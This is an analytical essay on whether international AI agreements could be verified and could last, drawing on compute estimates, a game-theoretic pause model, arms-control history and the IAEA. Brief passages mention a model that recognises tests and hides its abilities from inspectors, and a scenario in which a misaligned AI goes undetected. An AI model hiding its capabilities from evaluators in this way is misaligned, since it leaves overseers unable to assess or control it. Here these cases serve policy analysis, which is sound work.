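Plan A's estimates of hidden compute appear to conflict. Astral Codex Ten reports that inspectors could track 98.5% of existing chips. One of Plan A's authors, replying to a reader, estimated that a covert Chinese project would have about 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. But the untracked 1.5% of 200 million would be 3 million, six times as many.

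The figures measure different things. The table converts each of them to the same total of 200 million.

| Share of world compute | H100-equivalents | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 3 million | All existing chips that inspectors cannot locate |
| About 1% | 2 million | The most that each government thinks the other is hiding after a year |
| 0.1% to 1.4% | 200,000 to 2.8 million | What China could divert without leaving unambiguous evidence |
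| 0.25% | 500,000 | The covert project in one branch of Plan A |

The first figure is an upper limit on all the chips inspectors miss, and a single project would have only some of them. In Hamamoto's account, most of the missing chips either passed through smugglers who did not record their customers or were old chips that their owners had retired. Inspectors find about half of these with satellite images, and the two governments offer cash and legal amnesty for the rest. The third figure, a median of 1.5 million, comes from the AI Futures Project's supplement on covert projects, which assumes that China begins hiding chips a year before the deal. The covert project in the branch is therefore fairly small, but well within the estimated range.

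The larger figure matters for the claim that a covert project would need more than a decade. The AI Futures Project's central estimate is that a tenfold cut in research compute makes an intelligence explosion six times slower. About half of the 200 million chips are used for AI research, and an open race takes about a year to go from automated coding to superintelligence. If all 100 million research chips contribute to that year of progress, a project with 3 million, about one thirty-third as many, would need roughly 15 years. The group's 80% range for the slowdown implies 7 to 24 years.

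But rival companies duplicate much of one another's work. If the leading company could make the same progress in a year with only 25 million chips, a project with 3 million would take about five years, and one with 500,000 would still take about 20. On this rough arithmetic, the decade is a reasonable estimate for the covert project in the story, but much less secure for a government that managed to gather every chip the inspectors missed.

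The author was replying to a reader who asked why a covert project would need ten years to do one year of work when Plan A makes nearly all research public. The author answered that compute drives progress and, unlike an algorithm, cannot leak. This answer is sound as long as the Consortium can keep powerful new algorithms from appearing. The author also thinks covert projects would be far more worrying if the deal began when AI was already speeding up its own development. Plan A begins about a year before AI automates coding.

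Experience with chip tracking so far is not encouraging. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total compute and more than the covert project in the story uses. These chips went to many buyers, and some may be in data centres that China would declare under a treaty, which would also give inspectors access that customs officers lack. Even so, the top of Epoch's range is more than five times the bottom, so outsiders would start with a very uncertain count.

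Plan A puts the chance that a covert project both stays hidden and advances fast enough to win at less than 10%, and concludes that cheating would not be worthwhile. A reader objected in a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog that China might gain simply because the treaty slows America down, in which case a small hidden project would be a bonus, or insurance in case the deal collapsed. This is a fair criticism of the conclusion, since a project can be worth having even if it doesn't win. It is a weaker objection to the treaty itself, which can survive cheating that stays too small to decide the outcome.

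### Why time runs out during a pause

Gan models how quickly inspectors must find a violation, and how that changes as a pause goes on. In the model, a leader and a follower six months behind agree to stop improving their AI while they continue safety research. Companies keep installing chips, however, and either government may secretly resume development.

The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, or learning from the leader. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the capability gap each month and initially supplies 81% of the follower's progress. Its contribution shrinks as the gap narrows, because there is less left to learn. A follower that cheats from the start of the pause therefore needs 12 months to catch up with the leader, twice its original lag.

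The later a follower starts cheating, the less time it needs to get there. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research has diminishing returns, so each country's research capacity doubles every year. The follower would need only 8.6 months if it began cheating one year into the pause, and 5.7 months if it began after two years. The visible gap between the countries stays the same throughout, but the time available to respond shrinks.

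Governments then decide whether to comply. Each gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. If only one advances, it gets 3.2 and its rival gets 0.6. Gan calculates these payoffs from assumed values for survival and strategic control, along with the cost of development and a chance of catastrophe that rises from 10% when both pause to 40% when both race.

If inspectors catch the cheat in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both get the racing payoff of 1. Let *p* be the probability that they do. Complying is at least as good as cheating if

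2.5 ≥ 3.2(1 - *p*) + 1*p*

which requires *p* to be at least 0.32. Detection can therefore be far from certain and still deter. At this minimum, though, a government that cheats anyway has a 68% chance of getting away with it, so a country that fears irrational or badly informed leaders would want much more inspection.

Inspection also has to be affordable. In the model, inspectors make findings at an average rate of *m* per month, and each government pays 27*m*. Reaching the 32% chance within a window of *t* months takes a rate of 0.383/*t*, so halving the window doubles the cost. Neither government will pay more than 1.5, its gain from pausing instead of racing. Setting the cost equal to the gain gives

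*t* = 27 × 0.383/1.5 = 6.9 months

The follower's catch-up time falls below this threshold after 18.9 months, and from then on the inspection needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth. The date changes a lot under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.9 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspection costs twice as much | It cannot start |
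| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It cannot start |
| The rivals are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

The last two rows matter for any treaty that lets the weaker side catch up. A follower that relies on its own research does not slow down as it approaches the leader, so closer rivals have less time to respond. If the rivals are equal and a lead of only six months would be decisive, the pause cannot start at the baseline cost.

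Gan also tries risks closer to those in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a race from the start of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. The leader would then rather stay paused than restart after catching the follower cheating. The follower knows this, so inspection does not deter it from cheating. Great fear of AI, which makes governments want a pause, can therefore also weaken the threat to restart that enforces it. Safety research gradually makes a race more survivable, and the threat becomes believable after about six months. Under these risks, the pause can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

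These dates are illustrative, because Gan has no evidence for the values placed on survival and control, fixes the leader's own window at 12 months in the baseline, and leaves out false alarms and repeated renewals of the agreement. But the direction of the effect stays the same when the numbers change. If compute keeps growing during a pause, an inspection system that was fast enough at the beginning will eventually be too slow.

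The model's 12 months and Plan A's decade are compatible because they refer to different achievements. Gan's follower only has to catch up with a paused leader, mostly by learning from it, while Plan A's covert project has to complete an intelligence explosion. In Gan's baseline, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the top capability level first because it restarts on schedule and its own research is much faster. The shorter deadline applies only if a temporary lead is useful, perhaps for a cyberattack or as a bargaining threat.

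### When inspection creates a danger of its own

In Gan's model, the cost of inspection is staff and equipment. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspection has a more serious drawback. To show that it is complying, a state must reveal a good deal about its forces, and its rival can use that information to attack it. A deal is possible only if some level of inspection reveals enough to reassure one side without endangering the other. Often no such level exists, so the two states keep arming even though both would prefer a limit.

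Coe and Vaynman trace this problem through the great powers' interwar arms races, the Cold War and Iraq's weapons programmes after 1991. The Iraqi case shows that the fear can be reasonable. Iraq accused UN inspectors of spying for the United States, and in January 1999 American officials acknowledged that US intelligence agents had worked under cover on the inspection teams.

Adding this kind of loss to Gan's baseline shortens the agreement sharply. Suppose exposure sets each government back 0.5, a third of what it gains from the pause. That leaves only 1 to offset the burden of inspection, and the shortest workable window rises from 6.9 months to 10.3. The follower's catch-up time falls below 10.3 months before the sixth month. If the loss from exposure exceeds about 0.64, the pause cannot start.

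For AI, inspection could reveal the locations of data centres, weak points in their networks, and the design and military uses of models. Lawfare describes a possible remedy in privacy-preserving computation. One country runs an agreed program on its own private data, and the other receives the result with proof that the right program ran on the right data. This might let an inspector learn that no training run had exceeded a limit, without seeing the model or the data. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes putting simple monitoring devices in ordinary data centres and running these private checks in a special data centre that both sides trust.

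This is a good answer for work done inside declared buildings, if engineers can make the equipment reliable. Each government would still have to satisfy itself that the monitors were genuine, saw all the traffic, and contained no hidden channel for spying. AI Frontiers reports sceptics' concerns that a state could extract a device's secret keys or flip its bits with a laser. Cryptography also can't hide a building from the inspectors who visit it, or check a computer whose existence a government denies. To look for such a computer, inspectors may have to enter military bases, where Coe and Vaynman's problem is worst.

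The AI Frontiers article proposes letting inspectors see AI companies' secrets. It argues that this would change little, because employees already move between companies, publish their findings and discuss new methods on internal messaging systems, and foreign spies can bribe insiders or break into networks. The article compares its proposal to the inspections in which Americans and Russians counted nuclear warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. But counting warheads doesn't teach inspectors how to build a better missile, whereas seeing an AI company's code and experimental records might let a rival copy its work. Stealing some of that material is also harder than being given all of it.

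Because Plan A makes nearly all research public, inspectors have fewer secrets to steal. As Hamamoto describes it, the plan also makes some use of physical exposure by having China build its new data centres in Canada and the United States build its own in Mongolia, where the rival could move to seize them. If the deal failed, each owner would destroy its own chips rather than let the other capture them. These choices make inspection safer for the country that is behind, but they require the leader to give up much of its technical advantage. In Hamamoto's summary of Plan C, where the United States slows down without a treaty, talks with China fail because China insists on checking compliance for itself and Washington will not admit Chinese inspectors.

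### Opposite assumptions about the same technology

Özcan and colleagues assume in their Arms Race scenario that no country can verify what any other is doing, but in Diplomacy they assume that workable verification frameworks emerge. The two scenarios share the same years and most of the same technology, so the difference needs a political explanation.

In Diplomacy, a working group on verification exists from 2026 and scientists cooperate across borders, whereas the rivals in the Arms Race keep their projects secret. Inspectors can already count chips and read company records if governments admit them, so "unverifiable" in the Arms Race may mean mainly that neither country will let inspectors in. On this reading, verifiability is partly a result of earlier cooperation, and governments that wait for a crisis before they start testing equipment may have nothing ready to install.

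But the set assumes these opposite conditions without showing how they come about. In the Arms Race, the United States rejects China's offer of a pause on the ground that nobody could verify it, which Özcan and colleagues have already stipulated.

Their Diplomacy story handles this question better. Its limited deal of 2029 covers public releases, which everyone can see, and leaves internal research alone, so the treaty's terms convincingly match the means of checking them. The licensing treaty of 2031 is harder to assess. The story outlines how audits and site inspections would verify licensed companies' compliance, but it assumes there are no covert projects without explaining how inspectors would find one. In Unstable Pause, by contrast, diplomats' worries about monitoring chips do give reasons to doubt that compliance can be verified.

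*AI 2027* also gives a good reason for failure in December 2027, when neither government trusts the technology to expose cheating. Its later solution, chips that run only Consensus-1, works even if inspectors miss some ordinary chips. The scenario thus argues for its premise about the hardware, but it only stipulates that human officials could tell what they were installing. In the race ending, officials confirm that the chips are in place but do not discover that the AI on them is misaligned.

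Plan A argues for verifiability in the most detail, with reporting thresholds, an estimate of missing chips and a rule for how much a small project falls behind. This detail lets readers test its claims. One of the weak ones is that the Consortium soon becomes confident that it can prevent the theft of model weights, which lets research restart in January 2030. The AI Futures Project says that the date could slip without harming the plan, but that the countries must eventually agree on whether such theft is possible. It says that how they would find out still needs research, so this part of the premise is still an assumption.

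## Would an agreement last once it was signed?

Terms that suited both governments when they signed may later stop suiting one of them, however good the inspection is. Friedman notes that technology, leadership and relative power could all change in the meantime. An AI treaty might have to survive all three changes within a few years.

### Why institutions tend to persist

Institutionalists expect that regimes will tend to survive after the conditions that produced them have changed. Keohane's basic reason was that a regime is easier to keep than to create. Governments can't recover what they put into founding it by leaving, so they only have to decide whether its benefits exceed what it takes to maintain it.

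Other forces grow stronger with time. Officials learn to use the rules, and companies invest on the assumption that the rules will stay, then lobby to keep them. An institution's staff have careers to protect, and they tend to look for a new task when the original one is finished. A government that walks out also risks a reputation for unreliability.

An AI licensing agency could gain supporters in this way, since companies that had rebuilt their data centres to meet its standards would not want to compete with unlicensed rivals. But companies can also come to oppose the rules. Davidson, writing for Forethought, points out that Nvidia successfully lobbied Washington against export controls on its chips.

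### How often do international organisations die?

In 2020 the political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni published a count of 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005. Each had at least three member states and a permanent headquarters or secretariat. By 2015, 218 of them, or 39%, had ceased to exist.

Many of these deaths were reorganisations. Successors replaced 61 of the organisations, and another 40 merged with other bodies or became part of them. Members formally dissolved 58, and 48 lapsed through inactivity. Only four ended because their founding treaties expired. About a fifth of all the organisations ended without a successor.

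Early death was fairly uncommon. Forty-seven organisations, or 8% of those founded, died within ten years, and about 20% died within twenty. The risk fell with age and levelled off at around fifty years.

Some kinds of organisation lasted much longer than others. European bodies were seven times as likely to end as global ones. Technical and scientific bodies seldom ended, and when one did, another often took over its work. Security bodies were the most likely to end outright, and states tended not to replace them. Organisations with many members lasted longer, although this may be partly because successful organisations attract members.

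International organizations died most often around the two world wars, the Great Depression and the end of the Cold War. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's follow-up, *What Kills International Organizations?*, likewise finds that outside shocks are a leading cause. Major organizations are less likely to die, but *The Death of Major International Organizations* identifies 21 that have done so since 1815. In some of these cases, members decided that a replacement was worth its high cost or abandoned what they had invested.

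An AI inspectorate would do technical work for a security purpose, so it is unclear which of these death rates applies. The ideal number of members is also uncertain, because a small group can identify cheats more easily, as Axelrod and Keohane argued, but a large one seems more likely to survive. The data exclude organisations with only two members, so they don't cover a bilateral deal between Washington and Beijing.

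### Survival without compliance

An organisation can stay open long after its members have stopped pursuing its goals. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray 2018) examined 70 economic organisations between 1948 and 2013. It classed an organisation as alive if it was active and its members traded with each other at least as much as a standard model predicted from factors such as their size, distance and language. An organisation that still met but whose members traded less than that was a "zombie". About 52% of the organisations were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead.

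Trade is a rough measure of success, and an organisation classed as a zombie may do useful work in other areas. The Economic Community of West African States, founded in 1975 to integrate its members' economies, made little progress on trade but became an important peacekeeping organisation. Gray found that organisations were more likely to stay active if their secretariats could act independently and attract good staff. An AI agency might struggle to attract good staff because it would compete with AI companies for the same people.

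An institution can survive after losing a central function. The World Trade Organization's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. Countries can also follow a treaty that never took effect. The US Senate never approved the SALT II nuclear treaty of 1979, but both superpowers broadly observed its limits until the United States exceeded them in 1986. So if an AI agency is still operating in a scenario's 2035, it doesn't follow that anyone obeys it.

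### When governments walk out

States rarely withdraw formally from treaties. Between 1945 and 2010, they ratified multilateral treaties 74,255 times and withdrew 572 times, less than 1% as often. But many of those treaties required little of their members, so the figure is weak evidence about whether states would stay in a treaty that held back a country's most valuable industry.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, count 488 exits from international organisations since 1914. Withdrawals are often strategic, damaging and temporary. A government may leave as a last attempt to win changes it could not get as a member. In earlier work on about 200 withdrawals since 1945, they found that nationalism was not the main cause. Governments were more likely to leave when their preferences had diverged from those of other members,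 or when others had already left.

One member's departure does not necessarily harm an international organisation. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that an organisation is more likely to die when several members leave, but that the exit of a region's dominant power can prompt reform. A treaty between two AI powers is more fragile because either can end it by leaving. Even a broad agreement like Plan A's Consortium would probably fail if the United States or China left, since the remaining members could not restrain the country that left.

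### How four arms agreements ended

Arms control is a closer comparison than trade, and four well-known agreements all ended or broke down for different reasons.

| Agreement | Years in effect | What it limited | How it ended or broke down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972–2002 | Defences against long-range missiles | The United States withdrew |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1988–2019 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | The United States withdrew after accusing Russia of cheating |
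| New START | 2011–2026 | Long-range nuclear forces, including 1,550 deployed warheads each | Russia suspended it in 2023, and its term ran out in 2026 |
| Iran nuclear deal | From 2016 | Iran's nuclear programme | The United States left in 2018 |

The ABM Treaty had no end date, but either side could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001. The treaty had suited a contest between two superpowers, but he argued that the United States now needed defences against terrorists and hostile states with small missile forces.

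The INF Treaty also had unlimited duration, and it led the two sides to destroy almost 2,700 missiles by 1991. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and years of talks failed to settle the matter. The United States announced its withdrawal in February 2019 and also complained that the treaty left China free to build such missiles.

New START worked well at first. The United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections and exchanged about 25,000 notifications, according to International Intrigue's *The last US-Russia nuke pact dies*. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation but said it would still observe the treaty's numerical limits.

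New START had a ten-year term and allowed one five-year extension, which the parties used in 2021. The Arms Control Association's *Life After New START* explains that policymakers had expected a later agreement to replace it, but Russia would not negotiate seriously on American terms. New START expired on 5 February 2026, ending the last treaty limits on American and Russian nuclear arsenals. The White House said it wanted a "new improved and modernized treaty", according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *New START ends. But a one-year extension could bring many benefits* (2026). RUSI's *Beyond New START* had noted that the two governments could agree to stay within the old limits without a new treaty.

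The Iran deal worked for the shortest time. It took effect in January 2016, and President Trump took the United States out in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits. The deal was a political agreement that the Senate had never approved as a treaty, so a new president could easily leave it. Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019. In 2025 Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions.

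None of these agreements ended because inspectors failed to notice cheating. The United States detected the Russian missile, and Iran was complying when Washington left. Better verification would not have prevented the war in Ukraine, the change of American president or the new threats that worried Bush.

A more hopeful reading of the record is that, from 1972, Washington and Moscow limited their long-range nuclear forces in a series of agreements and kept negotiating successors as each treaty ended. But that habit took time to form, and two governments racing towards superintelligence might have only one chance to reach an agreement.

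### How can flexible terms help?

Barbara Koremenos argued in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001) that governments can protect an agreement by planning to renegotiate it. They often know that they will gain overall from cooperating but not how the gains will be divided. If the agreement runs for a limited initial period, they can see how the gains are divided and then adjust the terms.

Suppose a treaty produces a joint gain of 4 a year. Each side may get 2, or one may get 5 while the other loses 1. A government that fears losing 1 a year may refuse to sign a permanent treaty, or sign it and later withdraw. If the treaty lasts five years, that government can lose at most 5 before the parties can change the division. Renegotiation is worthwhile as long as it costs less than the future gains it preserves.

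Koremenos's main case is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Some non-nuclear states, including West Germany and Italy, resisted an unlimited commitment, so the negotiators set an initial term of 25 years. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely. But a fixed term helps only if the parties are still willing to bargain when it ends, as New START shows.

Exit clauses also make signing less risky, and they may keep a dissatisfied government in the agreement while it negotiates. For an AI agreement, Friedman recommends withdrawal periods, third-party dispute settlement, and domestic laws that can survive a change of leader.

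The length of the notice period matters more for AI than for missiles. The ABM and INF treaties required six months, and New START required three. One of Plan A's authors has suggested that a lead of only a few months in AI could be fatal. Notice would help the other side prepare if the limits remained in force until withdrawal took effect, but it would help much less if the departing government had secretly resumed development before giving notice.

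### Does AI move too fast for institutions to stick?

Whether an agreement lasts depends on whether governments would continue to lose more by leaving than they would gain. Suppose a government that left a treaty today would lose ten times what it gained. If the potential gain grows by 5% a year and the loss stays the same, leaving becomes worthwhile after about 47 years. If the gain grows by 50% a year, leaving becomes worthwhile in less than six.

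These invented numbers illustrate why slow-moving cases may be poor guides. Expertise and equipment lose value when the technology changes, so members have less to lose by abandoning them. Rising compute can also make an inspection system too slow. Companies under a cap forgo more income each year as the models they can't sell become more useful.

Rapid growth can also strengthen an agreement if members receive the benefits only while they stay. Under Plan A, members would lose their new data centres if the deal failed, so what they stood to lose by leaving would grow along with the temptation to leave. But the institution would have to handle its hardest problems early, before officials and companies had many years to adapt to it.

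### Permanent, adaptable and temporary agreements

In *AI 2027*, the dedicated chips that enforce the treaty would also make it very hard to leave, even if a government's later leaders wanted to. The chips are the scenario's reason to expect the treaty to last, but they also prevent the signatories from revising it, which proves disastrous in the race ending.

In Licensed Utopia, Özcan and colleagues give the treaty features that should help it last: a large membership, an agency with long experience of adapting, shared revenue, and a capability threshold that members can change without renegotiating the rest of the treaty.

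This is a good argument that the treaty could adapt, but the story follows the treaty for only about a year after signature. A supermajority can raise the threshold, so a major power might lose a vote on a matter it considers vital. Organisations founded between 1945 and 2014 more often have exit clauses if their members decide by weighted or majority vote than if they require unanimity. The story describes no exit clause and only assumes that the leading powers would accept such decisions.

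Unstable Pause, by Özcan and colleagues, explains more convincingly why an agreement might decay, because the causes it gives resemble those in the historical record. Its limited deal starts to erode after a little over two years, about as long as the United States stayed in the Iran deal after it took effect. In both cases a new American president changes course, although in the scenario neither government formally leaves. The scenario's deal also lacks a joint agency whose staff might defend it.

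Plan A assumes its deal will weaken over time, so it aims to finish the important work first. Astral Codex Ten, giving a contributor's own account, says the deal should achieve its purpose "within a decade or two". It notes that START and New START together lasted a few decades, while the Iran deal barely lasted two years. It adds that the risks from covert projects and cheaper training grow with time, and that delay leaves the world exposed for longer to dangers AI might help prevent, such as engineered pandemics.

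The AI Futures Project also takes seriously Plan S, an alternative that would halt the development of more capable AI. Some supporters hope it would delay such AI by more than 25 years. The group worries that even a well-run halt might collapse after about a decade and restart the race, with less safety research completed than under Plan A.

The team estimates a 48% chance that the deal will collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. At a constant yearly risk, it has about a 49% chance of lasting from 2029 to 2040 and a 27% chance of lasting twenty years. If a collapse would waste everything achieved so far, an extra year would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of solving alignment by about 7% of its current value, for example from 60% to more than 64%. The required gain is smaller if useful research survives the collapse, as much of it should under Plan A's publication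 rules.

The 48% estimate is six times the share of organisations that died in their first ten years, but it includes serious impairment, which Gray's results suggest is much more common than death. The estimate seems reasonable for a demanding agreement between rivals, though it means Plan A has a roughly even chance of failing before its work is done.

The lack of a clear procedure for settling disputes may make this worse. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* compares Plan A unfavourably with the World Trade Organization, whose dispute system was meant to produce different results from those that power alone would produce. Under Plan A, governments bargain case by case, so they are free to adapt but have few agreed ways to do so.

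Plan A argues for its time limit with specific mechanisms and by analogy to past treaties. It gives weaker reasons for expecting the deal to last until 2040. A president who took office in January 2029 could serve only until January 2037, so at least one successor would have to keep restraining American companies during the long pause, when AI would already match the best human experts.

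## What must be true for an IAEA for AI to work?

One way to protect an agreement from a change of president is to have an international agency verify compliance. The IAEA has outlasted a dozen American presidents, and it is most people's model for an AI inspectorate. But the great powers founded it only after a bolder plan had failed, and they have largely exempted themselves from its inspections.

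### The Baruch Plan and the agency that followed

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented the bolder plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to the plants that make material for bombs. The United States would give up its own bombs once these controls were working, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first and refused to give up the veto. The plan had effectively failed by the end of the year.

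*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look for lessons in this history. Some attribute the failure to the early Cold War, secrecy, worries about sovereignty and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work is included in the review, stress that Moscow saw the plan as a way to make the American lead permanent. They expect rivals to reject any AI proposal that does the same.

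President Eisenhower proposed something more modest in 1953, and the IAEA's statute took effect in 1957. Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, notes that this was a tense phase of the Cold War, so rivals can found an inspection agency even when relations are tense. But this agency required little of them. It was to spread civilian nuclear technology and check that nobody used its help for military purposes. At first its inspectors saw only the reactors and materials that governments had placed under its supervision.

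Broader inspection came with the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. It let the five countries that had tested a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons, though they promised to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire the bomb and to let the IAEA check all their nuclear material. In return they gained access to civilian nuclear technology, a clear case of issue linkage. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, the superpowers could agree on this only once each was able to destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading.

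### How inspectors count nuclear material

The IAEA's basic method resembles a stocktake. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships out 60 kg. It should have 90 kg left. If inspectors find only 82 kg, the missing 8 kg is a "significant quantity", roughly enough for a country to make one bomb.

| Material | Significant quantity | Goal for detecting a diversion |
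|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The one-month goal, which the IAEA (2025) restated in a letter to Iran, is based on how quickly a government could turn such material into a weapon. Inspectors have longer with low-enriched uranium because it would need further enrichment.

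Measurement is never exact. A large plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel might handle 8,000 kg a year, and a 1% measurement error would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also use seals, cameras and frequent visits. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites.

The agency also estimates how long each country would need to obtain enough material for a bomb, and inspects more intensively where that time is short. It counts two years or less as "near term", according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Based on Gan's model of a pause, an AI agency might have a year or less.

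When inspectors find a violation, they report it to the IAEA's Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. The Board can refer the case to the UN Security Council. As *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) points out, the agency itself has no power to act against the violator.

### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Until 1991 the IAEA's inspectors mainly checked the material that governments declared, and they missed a secret nuclear programme in Iraq. They regularly visited Iraq's nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha and found nothing wrong, while Iraqi scientists worked on enriching uranium in other buildings on the same site. The agency learned the extent of the programme only after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War.

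Its members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol. A country that accepts the protocol must declare much more, including some research and the manufacture of key equipment. Inspectors may also visit undeclared places at short notice and take samples to look for traces of nuclear material. The protocol is voluntary, and 47 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had not brought it into force by June 2025.

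Better inspection did not prevent the next war. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived Iraqi nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. Institutionalists expect good information to reassure governments, but the inspectors' correct finding did not reassure the United States.

In North Korea the agency detected the problem early. In 1992 inspectors took samples showing that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. When they asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. The Board referred the case to the Security Council in 1993. A 1994 deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme, but the deal collapsed in 2002 and North Korea expelled the inspectors. It tested a bomb in 2006, thirteen years after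 the referral.

The U.S. government's *U.S. Statement* (2025) notes that the IAEA has found nuclear material at undeclared locations in Iran. On 12 June 2025, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States later joined in. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

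In June 2026 the IAEA told its Board that it had been unable to verify 440 kg of Iran's highly enriched uranium for almost a year (IAEA, 2026). If all of it was enriched to 60%, the highest level Iran is known to have reached in quantity, it contained about 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. In September the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). Two months later inspectors could still visit only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*). By then the uranium had gone unverified for 17 months, and the agency's goal for such material is a gap of no more than one month.

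These three cases are the agency's hardest. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and only nine have them today. Alliances and the difficulty of building a bomb explain part of the difference. Inspection also mattered, because governments that were not seeking the bomb needed a way to show it.

### The leaders would have to admit inspectors

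An agency meant to stop an AI race would have to inspect the countries that the IAEA mostly leaves alone. The five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT admit inspectors voluntarily and only to selected facilities. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards at ten such facilities across all five countries, according to a summary by JAEA, Japan's atomic research agency. Governments could therefore found the IAEA without solving the problem that defeated Baruch's plan.

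Enforcement would also be harder. The United States and China can both veto Security Council action, so referring either of them to it would achieve little beyond publicity. As in a repeated game, the real penalty would be that the other country resumes its own programme.

They could also pressure the agency through its budget. Together they owe 45% of the IAEA's annual dues and increasingly pay late, according to Pearls and Irritations' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026). An EU statement put unpaid contributions for 2025 at €124.2 million, nearly a third of the total. In June 2026 the director general, Rafael Grossi, warned that without significant payments the agency would soon be unable to meet its legal obligations. Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, described further American limits on funding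 in October.

An easier bargain, modeled on the NPT, would have the United States and China jointly keep everyone else from getting dangerous AI. Both might want this, and other countries might accept it in return for access to AI services. But it would not limit the race between the two leaders, and most treaty branches are about that race.

A smaller nuclear agency may be a better model for the United States and China. Since the early 1990s, Brazil and Argentina have inspected each other's nuclear sites through a joint body, ABACC, with the IAEA as an outside check on both. This gives each rival direct knowledge of the other, which an American or Chinese president might trust more than a report from an international agency. However, ABACC has worked between neighbours whose rivalry was already fading.

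*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) counts the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, along with the IAEA and the NPT, among the strongest models for binding AI rules. The organisation's inspectors entered the territory of great powers and confirmed that Russia and the United States had destroyed their declared stocks. But by then both countries had concluded that chemical weapons were of little military use, which neither government thinks about AI.

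### What would an AI inspector count?

Chips look like the closest counterpart to uranium. In one respect they are easier to count, because they are separate objects with serial numbers, whereas plutonium may be a powder or a liquid that leaves traces in pipes. But the significant quantity of plutonium, roughly the amount needed for a bomb, is set by physics and has stayed the same for decades, while the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls as algorithms improve. If it halved every year, a threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents would have to drop to about 3,000 after five years, and the agency would have many more sites to inspect.

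Inspectors may also have to judge what a model can do, which is harder than measuring a quantity. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that an inspector can verify material without matching the skill of the people who handle it, but must be as capable as an AI system to assess its capabilities. The second claim seems too strong for every test, since an examiner can recognise a working answer without being able to produce it. It is more persuasive for a model that can recognise a test and hide its abilities.

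A version of this problem occurs in Multipolar World, one of the endings of Özcan and colleagues' Arms Race. After a nuclear standoff over Taiwan, the EU and several neutral countries station auditors at data centres and chip factories. Washington and Beijing reluctantly give the auditors more authority with each new crisis. The EU then argues that it can't monitor advanced AI without having its own. The two powers agree on condition that they jointly oversee European supply chains. The inspectors then become a third competitor, which is an unusual outcome for an inspection agency, but the story gives a plausible mechanism for it.

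### Could the IAEA take over AI licensing?

In Licensed Utopia, by the same team, the IAEA takes over licensing partly because time is short and partly because it already has expertise in verification.

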